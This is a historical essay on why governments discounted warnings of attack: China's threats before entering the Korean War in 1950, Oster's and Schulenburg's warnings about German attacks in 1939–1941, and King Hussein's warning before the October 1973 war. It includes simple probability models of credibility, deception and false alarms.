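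Distrust of Panikkar could justify only part of Washington's disbelief. Only he reported the specific condition about American troops, but Zhou's speech and Nie's statement had reached Washington by other routes. Panikkar also had not raised the alarm at every opportunity. Ovodenko notes that on 20 September he seemed to confirm the CIA's view that China was not taking a direct part in the war, while warning that crossing the 38th parallel might change this. If he had simply been passing on whatever would frighten the Americans, he would have had little reason to include the reassuring part.

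American intelligence also rejected reports of Chinese intervention from anti-communist sources inside China, because those sources, too, had political motives. India and China's Nationalists gave the same warning despite their opposite politics, but the agreement that analysts ignored was weaker evidence than it looks, because both had reasons to give the warning whether or not it was true. India wanted the Americans to stop, and the Nationalists wanted a wider war against the communists.

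The larger obstacle was that American officials already expected China to stay out. China had just finished a long civil war, its air force was new, and American bombers could easily reach its north-eastern industry. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene. In his memoirs, he described Zhou's words as a warning that deserved attention, but not an authoritative statement of policy. Acheson and others also believed that Moscow directed Beijing's foreign policy. By late September the Soviet Union seemed determined to keep out of the war, so officials inferred that China would too.

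The timing also made China's warnings harder to believe. A Chinese army arriving in July, when the defenders were hemmed in at Pusan, might have decided the war. By October it would meet a well-supplied and victorious enemy. The CIA told Truman on 12 October that the most favourable moment had passed, and MacArthur told him the same on Wake Island three days later. MacArthur thought China could get no more than 50,000 to 60,000 men across the Yalu, and that United Nations forces would slaughter them because the Chinese had no air cover.

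This reasoning assumed that China would intervene only to win the war on the best available terms. If its leaders mainly feared an American army on their border, their reason to fight grew as that army approached, whatever had happened to their military prospects. British intelligence suggested on 4 October that Mao's government saw American troops in North Korea as a threat to its survival. American officials found this hard to accept because they knew they had no plans to invade China and assumed their repeated assurances had made this plain. *The Ambassador in India (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* (Henderson, 1950), dated 6 October, reports that the ambassador had given the Indian government another memorandum explaining American policy. But in the same months Truman had sent a fleet to keep China from invading Taiwan, and American aircraft had hit targets on the Chinese side of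 the Yalu, which Washington said was an accident.

A few people in the State Department took the message seriously. The Office of Chinese Affairs, headed by Edmund Clubb, wrote on 3 October that nobody could safely regard Zhou's threat as a bluff. U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on north-east Asia, thought it probably was a bluff, but he recommended sending only South Korean troops north of the parallel to avoid the risk. The Joint Chiefs took the danger seriously enough to send MacArthur new instructions on 9 October to keep fighting if Chinese units appeared, as long as he saw a reasonable chance of success.

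### Whether the warning cost anything

Zhou's message to Panikkar was close to cheap talk, because he gave it in private, through a third country, and in words he could later have explained away. The public statements made it a little harder for China's leaders to back down, and the CIA noticed in early October that a renewed propaganda campaign was preparing the Chinese public for a possible confrontation. But the leaders faced no election, and phrases such as "stand idle" were vague enough that they could have treated almost any help for North Korea as keeping their word.

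China's army in Manchuria, the Chinese region north of the Yalu, was expensive and at least partly visible. On 8 September the CIA put it at 210,000 men and judged that intervention was well within China's capabilities. The deployment showed that China could fight, but it gave little evidence of whether China would fight in Korea. A government that only wanted to defend its border would also have moved troops there, and one that wanted to frighten the Americans might have done the same. James Wilkinson, the consul general in Hong Kong, suggested in September that any Chinese troops in the region had been "planted for U.S. consumption".

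China could have sent an unmistakable signal by openly moving a large force into North Korea before the Americans got there. This would have been far riskier for a China that was bluffing, because American aircraft could have attacked the troops, forcing China to fight or withdraw in public.

Another reason no such signal came in the first days of October was that China's leaders had not agreed to fight. On 3 October the Soviet ambassador relayed a message to Stalin in which Mao said that China would not send troops for the moment because the consequences might be extremely serious, but that the decision was not final. Historians found the message in Russian archives in the 1990s. According to an account on the website commonprogram.science, many members of the Politburo stressed the dangers when they met on 4 and 5 October. Peng Dehuai, who would command the Chinese forces, sided with Mao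 and recalled that Japan had used Korea as a springboard for its invasion of China. Stalin was then unwilling to provide air cover at once, which reopened the question. Mao (1950) reported only on 13 October, in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*, that the Politburo had agreed unanimously that entering the war would be to China's advantage.

So on 3 October Zhou was threatening something his government might or might not do. The officials who called the threat a bluff turned out to be wrong, but even a perfectly informed spy in Beijing could not have told them that night that China was certain to fight.

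### Hiding the army

Once China had decided to enter the war, it tried hard to hide the decision from the Americans. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) describes how Chinese troops marched into Korea over winding mountain roads and hid every man, animal and piece of equipment by day. If a unit had to march in daylight and aircraft appeared, each man had to stand still, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November MacArthur's headquarters believed it faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese soldiers, when there were over 300,000.

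In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling was puzzled that China had hidden its entry into the war, since a surprise attack could not deter anyone, while a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the Americans to settle for what they already held. Slantchev's answer is that a strong state in a crisis has incompatible aims. It wants its opponent to think it strong, so as to get better terms, but if there is going to be a war anyway, it wants the opponent to think it weak and come unprepared.

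He builds this into a model. China knows whether it is strong or weak, and the United States does not. China makes a demand. If the United States rejects it there is a war, but the United States can first choose to bring in more forces. Suppose a strong China would win with a probability of 80 per cent against an opponent that had not reinforced and 50 per cent against one that had, while for a weak China the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Reinforcing costs the United States 15 per cent of the value of what is at stake. If q is the probability it gives to China being strong, it gains by reinforcing when

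0.3q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.15

which means when q is above 25 per cent.

Suppose the United States initially puts the chance that China is strong at 40 per cent, and each side would lose a further 5 per cent of the stake by fighting. Slantchev's formula then gives an equilibrium in which a strong China pretends to be weak half the time, by making the same small demand as a weak China. The probability that China is strong and makes the small demand is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability that it is weak and does so is 0.6. After a small demand, the United States therefore lowers its estimate from 40 per cent to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 per cent, and does not reinforce. A strong China that makes the large demand reveals its strength and may get better terms, but it also faces a greater risk of war, against an opponent that has prepared for one.

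Deception can become less common when surprise is more valuable. If a strong China's chance of beating an unprepared enemy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, it pretends to be weak only 30 per cent of the time. The United States now has more to lose from being unprepared, so it reinforces once it sees a 17 per cent chance that China is strong. Small demands must therefore come from weak states more often to keep it from reinforcing.

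In Slantchev's account of Korea, the large demand was for all United Nations forces to stay south of the parallel, while the small one objected only to Americans crossing it. He thinks the American conclusion was justified, although badly wrong, because China had done so little to back up its words. Beijing had made no visible preparations for air raids, had not mobilised its economy, and had not acted in the period just after Inchon.

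The argument fits November very well. After the first clashes the Chinese withdrew into the mountains, and Peng later wrote that he had deliberately shown weakness to draw the enemy forward. On 11 November Zhou sent a telegram declining an invitation to join the Security Council's discussion of MacArthur's report on the Chinese intervention, which gave up a chance to deliver a warning in person. People's China printed the telegram in full as *China's Statement to U.N. on the Illegal MacArthur Report* (1950). China also continued to describe its soldiers as volunteers.

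Slantchev's model fits early October less well, because it treats China as a single player that knows how strong and determined it is, and on 3 October China's leaders were still arguing. The small demand may also have been sincere rather than a feint, if Zhou hoped it would keep the Americans away from the border without much sacrifice. The Chinese record leaves some doubt about whether he made the demand in that form. Slantchev acknowledges that his sketch leaves out domestic politics in both countries and that war may have been unavoidable by November.

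### Could a believed warning have prevented the war?

Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960), the first major study of China's decision to enter the war, presented it as reluctant and defensive. Whiting argued that China tried to deter the United States by political means and fought when that failed, so the United States might have avoided war with China if it had believed the warnings. In a 1992 article in *International Security*, Thomas Christensen used Mao's telegrams, which had since become available, to argue that the opportunity was narrower. He thought there was still a chance of peace before American troops crossed the 38th parallel, but that stopping afterwards at the narrow neck of the peninsula, as some later critics of MacArthur proposed, would probably only have given Mao time to prepare a bigger attack. Christensen also stressed that a threat works only if the other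 side expects to be safe when it complies. American protection of Taiwan made it hard for Beijing to believe any such assurance.

Chen (1994) disagreed, arguing in *China's Road to the Korean War* that Mao had been inclined to intervene since August, well before the Americans approached the parallel, and wanted a victory over the United States that would strengthen the revolution at home and China's standing abroad. If so, China's threat was sincere, but its implied promise to stay out if the Americans stopped at the parallel was not, since it might have intervened anyway.

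The documents partly support both sides. China had been building up its border army since July, which is hard to reconcile with a last-minute decision, and Mao pressed for war against colleagues who did not want it. But he also told Stalin that he would hold back, when he could have agreed to enter the war. An American halt would have given Mao's reluctant colleagues their best argument against entering. It seems more likely than not that a halt in the first week of October would at least have delayed China's entry, though nobody can show that it would have prevented it.

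In his 2013 article *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War*, Jonathan Mercer asked why people find a threat credible at all. He treats credibility as a belief based partly on feeling, so people can be more certain than their evidence warrants, and two audiences can draw opposite conclusions from the same costly act. This helps explain why American officials were so confident that China would not intervene. Acheson called intervention mad, and felt so sure of his own country's good intentions that he expected Beijing to see them too. Mercer's account is less help in explaining the disagreement inside the State Department, because Clubb and Johnson presumably shared most of their colleagues' feelings about communism and the United States. Clubb did, however, have long experience of China, which is a reason for a different prior.

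Given what Washington knew on 3 October, it was reasonable to think that China would probably stay out of open war. It was harder to justify acting as if the remaining risk were small enough to ignore. Johnson also thought the threat was probably a bluff, but he still proposed a precaution. The Joint Chiefs and Acheson had a serious counterargument, that an undefeated North Korea could invade again. But they weighed that danger against a war they expected to win easily, so they underestimated the damage Chinese intervention could do as well as its probability.

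In late October Chinese soldiers were fighting and dying in Korea, which made disbelief much harder to justify. American commanders still interpreted this in a way that let them keep most of their earlier beliefs. American intelligence had identified units from five Chinese divisions south of the Yalu, but no more than a regiment from each. General J. Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, thought China might be trying to save face, since Zhou had promised not to stand idle. By mid-November MacArthur's intelligence staff was reporting strong signs, from Chinese Nationalist sources, that China meant to commit its forces on a large scale. MacArthur still attacked on 24 November, with about 440,000 men and the promise that they would be home by Christmas. The war lasted until July 1953 and ended with the front line close to the 38th parallel.

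## German insiders who warned of German attacks, 1939–1941

Between October 1939 and May 1940, Colonel Hans Oster of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, Major Bert Sas, when Hitler meant to attack in the west. Oster knew that he was committing treason. In May 1941 the German ambassador in Moscow, Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, spoke without Berlin's permission to a Soviet envoy about the danger of war. When someone inside a hostile state gives a warning against that state's wishes, the listener has to work out who sent him as well as whether he is right.

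### A date that kept moving

Oster and Sas met in 1932 and became close friends during the Berlin Olympics of 1936, according to Tigchelaar (2005) in *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster*. Sas passed on what Oster told him without naming his friend, and added his own observations. He correctly predicted the 1939 attack on Poland, but many of his superiors thought he exaggerated. When he reported in May 1939 that Germany had strong parachute and airborne forces, colleagues in The Hague joked that they would catch the men with pitchforks (De Jong 1969, *Het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden in de Tweede Wereldoorlog*, the official Dutch history of the war).

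In late October Oster told Sas that Hitler now planned to attack the Netherlands too, although it was neutral. Dutch intelligence had sent a retired officer to Germany to sound out people he had known there in the First World War. None had heard of a coming attack, so he advised his superiors not to take Sas seriously. This was a poor test, because people outside the planning would have given the same answer whether or not an attack was coming.

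On 4 November the British minister in The Hague warned the Dutch government that Germany would attack on the 12th. Sas was in the city at the time, but nobody told him about the report or asked him to check it. He returned to Berlin, where on 7 November Oster gave him the same date. Sas took the next night train back to tell the prime minister, two other ministers and the commander-in-chief, General Reynders. He expected them to be shocked, but they were suspicious. Sas grew so agitated that he jumped up, raised two fingers and offered to swear that the attack would come on the 12th. The prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, replied that Sas could hardly swear to something that had not happened yet.

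De Geer had a point, because Oster knew only that Hitler had ordered an attack for 12 November, and Hitler postponed it on the same day that Oster passed on the date.

| Oster's report to Sas | The German plan |
|---|---|
| 7 November 1939: attack on 12 November | Hitler moved the date to 15 November that day, and then to the 19th. |
| 13 January 1940: attack on 14 January | Hitler had already changed the date to 17 January. |
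| By 15 January: attack postponed to 20 January | Correct, but Hitler then put it off until the spring. |
| Early April: invasion of Denmark and Norway imminent | Germany invaded both on 9 April. |
| 9 May: attack on 10 May | Germany attacked at dawn on 10 May. |

De Jong counts eight more dates that Hitler set and dropped between 12 November and 9 January. He concludes that the postponements came from Hitler's impatience and bad weather, and were not a trick. The orders of the Supreme Command of the Armed Forces (1939) show how provisional the dates were. One December order set a deadline of six in the evening on the 27th for the next decision, which made 1 January the earliest possible day for the attack. On the 27th Hitler postponed it again, citing the weather.

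Sas had reported a provisional order as a forecast. If he had reported the order with its conditions, the lack of an attack on 12 November would have been weak evidence against his source, because most genuine orders that winter also passed without an attack. Instead, Tigchelaar writes, Sas's credibility sank to nothing. Sas also shared his news with the Belgians, and by January their attaché in Berlin was forwarding it to Brussels with a note that he thought it unreliable. The attaché was right to doubt the date that time, because Oster had not heard of Hitler's latest change.

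The Dutch government acted on the November warnings. It cancelled all military leave, which sent about 40,000 men back to their units. It also ordered the flooding of more than 5,000 hectares in front of the main defensive line, according to *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken*. De Jong gives much of the credit to Queen Wilhelmina and to the defence minister, Adriaan Dijxhoorn, who told Sas that he trusted his reports. Dijxhoorn took Sas's warning seriously because it agreed with the British one. Reynders remained unconvinced and stopped Sas from seeing the queen. Hendrikus Colijn, a former prime minister, told a journalist that Sas was a dangerous madman who ought to be locked up.

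It was reasonable to doubt the date in November. The army's decision to isolate Sas, its best-placed observer in Berlin, is harder to defend, especially because he had given the same date as the British without knowing about their warning.

### Why Oster looked like a plant

A plant is someone the enemy sends to pass on false information. On 9 November, the day after Sas offered his oath, the SS security service used plants to kidnap two British agents. Its men had posed as German officers plotting against Hitler and lured the agents to Venlo, on the Dutch border. The SS men also fatally wounded a Dutch lieutenant, Dirk Klop, who had been Sas's assistant in Berlin.

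Oster really was a German officer plotting against Hitler, so his true story closely resembled the false one. He had even asked Sas to join a coup. Sas reported the invitation to The Hague, and Tigchelaar writes that this made people there believe him less. Some on the general staff came to think the Germans were using him to leak false information and cause confusion.

Dutch commanders could also think of reasons for Germany to spread a false alarm. On 10 January 1940 a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, carrying a major who had plans for the western attack. He managed to burn only some of them. The papers were genuine, but Reynders called the affair part of a war of nerves, and his intelligence chief thought the botched burning looked staged. De Jong describes a more specific suspicion, that Germany wanted to provoke the Allies, Belgium and the Netherlands into countermeasures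 that would reveal their plans. Dutch ministers also feared giving Hitler an excuse to say that the Netherlands had abandoned its neutrality.

General Henri Winkelman, who replaced Reynders early in 1940, also had a moral objection. Over lunch, Sas described his informant as a senior German officer who hated Hitler, and Winkelman answered that he found the man contemptible. Oster's deception of his own government gave the Dutch no particular reason to think he was deceiving them, though soldiers may well hesitate to rely on an officer who betrays his own army. Oster told Sas that people could call him a traitor, but that he was a better German than those who ran after Hitler.

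Winkelman acted on the last warning despite his contempt. On the evening of 9 May Oster checked that nobody had cancelled the attack, and Sas telephoned The Hague to say that it would come at dawn. RealClearHistory's *End of Phoney War and Fall of France* (2017) reports that Oster supplied the exact date as early as 3 May. He can hardly have known it then, because, according to De Jong, the final decision reached the German high command only at about eight on the evening of the 9th.

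Winkelman ordered the frontier forces to be ready by three in the morning and had roads in the east blocked. He left the large bridges standing because he trusted their guards, and he set aside no troops in the west to meet a major airborne landing. German bombers flew across the country to the North Sea, so Dutch observers assumed they were heading for England. The bombers then turned round and attacked the airfields, and the airborne troops followed. The Dutch army surrendered within five days. Its commanders believed Sas about the date by the evening before the attack, but they might have gained more from believing his report on airborne forces a year earlier.

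### What Schulenburg told Dekanozov

By the spring of 1941 Germany was massing troops along the Soviet border. Schulenburg, ambassador since 1934, wanted to keep the peace. Wenzel notes in *Die Deutsche Botschaft Moskau im Zeichen des Hitler Stalin Paktes 1939 1941* that he was convinced Stalin did too. When Schulenburg saw Hitler in Berlin on 28 April, Hitler denied planning a war with Russia, but Schulenburg did not believe him. On 5, 9 and 12 May he met Vladimir Dekanozov, the Soviet envoy to Germany, who was visiting Moscow.

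In the best-known version of these talks, Schulenburg told Dekanozov outright that Hitler would attack on 22 June, and Stalin then told the Politburo that disinformation had now reached the level of ambassadors. Historians usually trace Stalin's remark to the recollections of Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member, which were published decades later. Mikoyan could have heard Stalin himself, but he knew only second-hand what Schulenburg had said. The date is also doubtful, because Hitler settled on 22 June only on 30 April, after Schulenburg had seen him, and would have had no reason to tell an ambassador from whom he was hiding his plans.

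Dekanozov's own record of the first talk survives (Dekanozov 2019, *From the diary of the plenipotentiary representative of the USSR in Germany*). Its archival title gives the subject as the end of the Balkan campaign and future relations between the two countries. In *Grand Delusion* (1999), Gabriel Gorodetsky argued from the Soviet records that Schulenburg gave no plain warning and was seeking conciliation. Schulenburg talked about rumours of war as a danger in themselves and suggested that Stalin write to Hitler. When Dekanozov returned with Stalin's agreement to exchange letters, Schulenburg had to admit that he had been speaking on his own initiative.

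Gustav Hilger, the embassy counsellor who accompanied Schulenburg, remembered the talks as a warning. In his memoirs he complained that Dekanozov kept asking whether he and Schulenburg were speaking for their government. Hilger thought that Dekanozov could not imagine two German diplomats risking their lives to prevent a war, and so assumed that Hitler had sent them. Both accounts may be right, because Schulenburg may have intended a warning even though the message that reached Stalin was mostly a proposal for negotiations.

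Mikoyan's story is therefore weak evidence that Stalin rejected a clear warning from Schulenburg. The remark itself is more plausible, because Stalin certainly dismissed another German insider's warning as disinformation. Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in the German air ministry, was secretly informing Soviet intelligence, which in mid-June sent Stalin his report that preparations for the attack were complete. Stalin wrote on the report, with an obscenity, that its author was a disinformer, not a source. The Nazis executed Schulze-Boysen in December 1942.

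### The ultimatum that never came

German deception gave Stalin an explanation for nearly everything he heard. The Germans first presented the build-up in the east as cover for an invasion of England. They later encouraged rumours that the troops were there to pressure Moscow, and that demands for grain, oil or territory would come before any fighting. Stalin expected an ultimatum and was ready to bargain. *Analytical List of Documents* catalogues German papers on a meeting on 15 April at which a Soviet official reopened talks about a disputed stretch of border, and Moscow then accepted the German line. On 14 June Soviet newspapers printed a statement denying that Germany had made any demands. The statement was partly an invitation to Berlin to make some, but Berlin did not answer.

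A troop build-up and an anxious ambassador were as consistent with attempted extortion as with invasion. The ambassador's hints may even have been evidence against invasion. Suppose Stalin thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a surprise attack and an 80 per cent chance that Germany only wanted concessions. An ambassador under orders might hint at war in 40 per cent of cases if Berlin wanted concessions, but in only 10 per cent if it wanted surprise. His hints should then lower the probability of an attack to about 6 per cent. If he was speaking on his own account, those two figures might well be reversed, and the same hints should raise the probability to 50 per cent. Dekanozov was therefore right to keep asking whether the ambassador was acting under orders, though he had no way to check the answer.

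Stalin also believed that the German leadership was divided, with some generals wanting war and the diplomats wanting a settlement. Schulenburg could therefore be sincere but speak for only one faction. If the generals were looking for a pretext, a visible Soviet alert might give them one. On 10 May, during the talks, Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess flew to Scotland, which made Stalin also fear that Britain and Germany were coming to terms.

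Viktor Suvorov explained Stalin's behaviour differently, claiming that Stalin was preparing to attack Germany first, but Gorodetsky (1989) criticised Suvorov for serious errors and for not consulting the Western literature. Stalin expected Germany to make demands first, which is enough to explain why he discounted Schulenburg. That expectation had some basis, because Germany was still fighting Britain, was receiving large Soviet deliveries, and had made demands before it moved against Czechoslovakia and Poland. But it had attacked Yugoslavia in April without an ultimatum. By June, warnings were arriving from many places, and even Stalin's own envoy, Dekanozov, was reporting that an invasion was close. The website Weapons and Warfare reports that Stalin evidently concluded on 21 June that someone had fed Dekanozov disinformation. A remark about disinformation and ambassadors would fit that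 episode at least as well as Schulenburg's talks in May.

### What the risk of execution proves

Oster could have been executed for giving his warnings, but that risk could not show that he was sincere, because a plant would have had his superiors' permission and faced no such danger. Suppose there was a 1 per cent chance that an officer in Oster's position would betray his country out of conviction, and a 5 per cent chance that German intelligence would send someone to tell the same story. Anyone who told it was then five times as likely to be a plant as a real traitor. Harsher punishment would make the story even less credible, because it would deter real traitors without reducing the number of plants.

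The danger did help against other suspicions, because few boasters or sellers of gossip would risk execution, and a listener who knew the risk could largely rule them out. Officials in The Hague could not do even that, because Sas was hiding Oster's name and they could not see the risk Oster was taking. Revealing the name would have greatly increased the danger. Jan van de Plassche of Dutch intelligence went to Berlin behind Sas's back to find the source, and talked to Admiral Canaris, the head of the Abwehr. On the night of 9 May, Van de Plassche rang Sas on an open line to check the last warning, and German eavesdroppers heard him. Hitler demanded the traitor's arrest, but Tigchelaar writes that the Gestapo never connected Oster with Sas. The SS hanged Oster in April 1945 after investigating the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. The Nazis had hanged Schulenburg over the same plot five months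 earlier.

A better test for a plant is how much his information could harm the state that supposedly sent him. Intelligence services do give away true secrets to build up an agent's reputation, but they prefer secrets that are stale or harmless. Sas's warning about Denmark and Norway was current and could have harmed Germany. He telephoned it to The Hague on 3 April 1940, six days before a largely seaborne invasion that the British navy might have intercepted. Suppose a genuine source would have passed on such a warning nine times in ten, and a plant's superiors would have allowed it one time in ten. The warning would then raise the odds that Oster was genuine ninefold, from 1:5 to 9:5, or from about 17 per cent to about 64 per cent. Sas also sent a telegram with more details, but it went astray and the Dutch foreign minister never saw it.

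The Dutch could also have compared Oster's dates with German troop movements. De Jong notes that units began moving towards the frontier on the night of 10 January, after Hitler ordered the attack for the 17th. If several such movements had matched the dates Oster gave and stopped when he reported a postponement, they would have been evidence that his warnings were sound, even though no attack came.

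Some precautions were sensible even if the informant was a plant. Flooding Dutch fields and guarding Dutch bridges gave Hitler no serious pretext for an attack, but inviting French troops in would have. Stalin had less freedom because mobilisation can look like preparation for an attack, but he could have moved aircraft back from the border without threatening anyone.

A deserter who warns of an attack takes a risk that a planted agent would find hard to accept. Alfred Liskow, a German soldier, swam across the river Bug on the evening of 21 June 1941 to tell the Red Army that Germany would attack the next morning. The Soviets now held him and would know within hours whether he was lying. Yet Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet chief of staff, recalled that when he reported a deserter's warning to Stalin that evening, Stalin asked whether German generals might have planted the man to provoke a conflict.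 This deserter was not necessarily Liskow, since *Wilhelm and Alfred Meet Stalin* (Beach Combing, 2018) describes a second one, Wilhelm Korpik. Stalin then approved an alert for the border districts, with instructions not to respond to provocations, but it reached many units too late.

Soviet propaganda was presenting Liskow to the public within days of the invasion, which makes it very hard to believe the popular story that Stalin ordered his execution the night he defected, for spreading disinformation. War History Online's *Hero to Traitor* describes a warm welcome, followed by a conflict with the Soviet leadership that led to his death. Wikipedia's *Alfred Liskow* lists his date of death as unknown, and even names a different regiment from the one Beach Combing gives. If the Soviets did kill him after a later quarrel, his death is not evidence that Stalin thought he was a plant.

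## Egypt's threats and Jordan's warning before the war of October 1973

In the war of June 1967 Israel took the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria, and for the next six years its soldiers faced the Egyptian army across the Suez Canal. Anwar Sadat, who became president of Egypt in 1970, said repeatedly that he would fight to get the land back. On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt and Syria attacked together at about two in the afternoon. Israel's leaders had accepted only that morning that war was coming. They had discounted Sadat's warning largely because they had heard it so many times, whereas Truman's officials in 1950 had disbelieved a new kind of warning.

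### Deadlines that passed

Sadat declared 1971 "the year of decision", but the year ended without one. In 1972, according to Harkabi in *September 21, 1973*, he vowed to push Israel out of the occupied land by the Prophet Muhammad's next birthday, and he missed that date too.

A public vow with a deadline should make it harder for a leader to back down, and Sadat did face trouble at home for breaking his. Riots broke out in Egypt in January 1972, just after the first deadline, and his government had to censor the press more heavily. But he stayed in power, which suggested to foreigners that he could survive breaking the next vow too. His broken vows also gave him more and more reason to act. Harkabi remarks that broken promises risked a military revolt, though losing a war would have risked one too.

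In July 1972 Sadat sent home thousands of Soviet military advisers. Egypt gave up a lot by doing this, and the move was hard to interpret. It freed him from an ally that did not want a war, but it seemed to deprive him of the help he would need to fight one. The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies* describes it as puzzling that Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, missed the signal even though he wanted the Soviets out of the Middle East. Kissinger later said that he had not taken Sadat very seriously, because Sadat was always "making terrible threats, which he never implemented".

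Sadat also tried private diplomacy. On 25 February 1973 a secret channel opened between his adviser Hafez Ismail and Kissinger, while Sadat prepared his army for a limited war to force negotiations if his offer failed (Kipnis, 2023). Ismail's warning that war would follow if diplomacy failed was true, but Egypt could have made it just as easily if it had been bluffing.

That spring Egyptian forces gathered near the canal. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser, was spying for Israel from inside Sadat's circle. In April he sent the code word for imminent war to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and told its chief, Zvi Zamir, that the attack would come in mid-May. Israeli military intelligence, under General Eli Zeira, put the probability of war at "very low". The government still ordered a costly alert, Blue-White, and called up some reservists, but no attack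 came.

This made Zeira look like a good forecaster, but it was weak evidence of skill, because an analyst who always predicted peace would also have been right in May. Brookings' *Enigma*, by the former CIA officer Bruce Riedel, adds that when the Egyptian exercise ended, the anti-aircraft missiles and much of the artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal. Although the alarm was false, the exercise left Egypt better placed to attack.

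### The Concept

After the war Israel set up an inquiry under its chief justice, Shimon Agranat. The interim report of the Agranat Commission (1974) blamed the surprise first of all on an assumption that Israelis called "the conception" (usually "the Concept" in English). According to this assumption, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

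The first part of the Concept came from Egypt. Marwan had volunteered his services to the Mossad around 1969 and brought it documents from the top of the Egyptian state, including minutes of Nasser's meetings in the Kremlin. He reported that Sadat thought he needed long-range aircraft to hit Israeli air bases, and Scud missiles that could threaten Tel Aviv and deter Israel from bombing Cairo. The Soviet Union would have to supply both. Analysts could therefore defend the Concept, at first, as an accurate report of what Sadat believed.

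They added their own belief that an Arab offensive was bound to fail and the Arabs would therefore not start one for years. Shai, in *Golda Meir*, treats this as a separate conception, that the Israeli army deterred Egypt and Syria regardless of their weapons. The two beliefs supported each other. Analysts could easily test the first against a list of Soviet deliveries, but the second was harder to test because each quiet month seemed to confirm that deterrence was working.

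By the autumn the first belief was out of date. After April, Marwan reported that Sadat now thought anti-aircraft missiles would give enough cover for an army to cross the canal and advance only about five miles. The Soviets delivered Scuds in August, though these were not ready for use by October. Sadat needed only a war big enough to restart negotiations, which he could fight without reconquering Sinai. The Israelis, like Dean Acheson in 1950, considered only whether their enemy could win.

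In Israel Hayom's *Mossad, Military Intel briefed king during Yom Kippur War*, Aharon Levran, an Israeli intelligence officer at the time, blamed the failure on "the curse of abundance", arguing that Marwan's reports were so good that analysts neglected everything else. This can explain only part of the failure, because analysts who simply deferred to Marwan would have dropped the Concept when he did. They seem to have trusted his reports about what Sadat lacked more than his report that Sadat had decided to do without it.

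### What Hussein told Golda Meir

On the evening of 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister. Their countries were officially at war, but the two had been meeting for years. About two weeks earlier, Hussein had met Sadat and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, in Cairo.

Hussein told Meir that Sadat and Assad would not tolerate the existing situation much longer. They had asked whether Jordan would join an attack, and he had told them to leave him alone. A very sensitive source in Syria had also reported that the Syrian army was ready and in position to attack. Meir asked whether Egypt would join in, and Hussein said he thought Egypt and Syria would cooperate.

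Hussein gave no date, and he probably could not have given the right one. According to Marwan, Sadat chose 6 October on the same day that Hussein saw Meir, and at first told nobody.

Witnesses and historians disagree about how firm the warning was. Brookings presents it as a clear message that war was coming. Levran, who sat in the next room with the king's aides, quotes Hussein as adding that nobody knew whether the Syrian deployment meant anything: "I have my doubts, and no one can be sure." Meron Medzini, who ran Israel's Government Press Office in 1973, takes a middle position in *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir* (Middle East Institute, New Delhi), writing that the king was unsure how to interpret the report but said Israel had to treat it as fact. All three accounts are consistent with Hussein being certain where the Syrian army was but not knowing what Assad meant to do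 with it.

Hussein took a great risk by meeting Meir. Other Arabs would have called him a traitor, and his grandfather, King Abdullah, who also held secret talks with Israelis, had been assassinated. But he ran that risk whatever he told her, so it was no evidence for this warning in particular. Mentioning a source in Syria was risky only if the source existed, so it did little to show that he was telling the truth. Better evidence is that an invented warning would have damaged his standing with Meir. Israel had mobilised troops at his request when Syria invaded Jordan in September 1970, and he might need such help again.

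The Israelis could also think of reasons for Hussein to exaggerate the likelihood of war. He hoped to frighten Meir into starting peace talks, and he feared that a war would drag Jordan in. Medzini thinks his main fear was that Israel would use a war to drive the Palestinians of the West Bank into Jordan. Medzini also reports that Hussein had warned of an inevitable war in April and again on 9 May, just before the crisis that came to nothing, but Brookings describes his earlier talks that year as much milder. If Medzini is right, Hussein, like Marwan, had already raised a false alarm before the autumn.

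Meir telephoned her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, during the meeting. The next day Zeira and his head of research, Aryeh Shalev, dismissed the warning as too vague and probably guesswork, and Dayan thought Hussein was exaggerating. Lieutenant-Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who ran military intelligence's Jordan desk and had listened in, told Shalev that Hussein meant war with both Egypt and Syria. Shalev called him an alarmist. On 30 September the CIA passed on another report from Hussein, that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack at twilight. The Israelis dismissed that too. The report added detail, but it came from the same Syrian informant, so it did not independently confirm the first warning.

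Hussein's warning deserved caution as a prediction of war within days, but it should have counted for more as a test of the Concept, which held that Syria would not attack without Egypt. If Syria was about to attack, the Concept implied that Egypt was too. Zeira and Shalev were instead sure that Egypt would not fight, so they concluded that the Syrian army must be in position for some other purpose.

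Despite his doubts, Dayan visited the Golan on 26 September and began sending parts of the 7th Armoured Brigade there as a precaution. By 6 October, this had doubled the number of Israeli tanks on the Golan. The Syrians still had about eight times as many, but Brookings credits the reinforcement with saving the Golan.

### What false alarms should teach

Israel was right to learn something from the war scares of late 1971, late 1972 and the spring of 1973, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose Israel starts at even odds that Egypt is serious about war, a serious Egypt attacks after half of its mobilisations, and an Egypt that is not serious never attacks. A mobilisation that ends without an attack is then half as likely if Egypt is serious as if it is not, so each of the three scares halves the odds that Egypt is serious, from 1:1 to 1:2, 1:4 and then 1:8.

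| Mobilisations without war | Probability that Egypt is serious | Probability that the next one ends in war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/4 (25%) |
| One | 1/3 | 1/6 (17%) |
| Two | 1/5 | 1/10 (10%) |
| Three | 1/9 | 1/18 (6%) |

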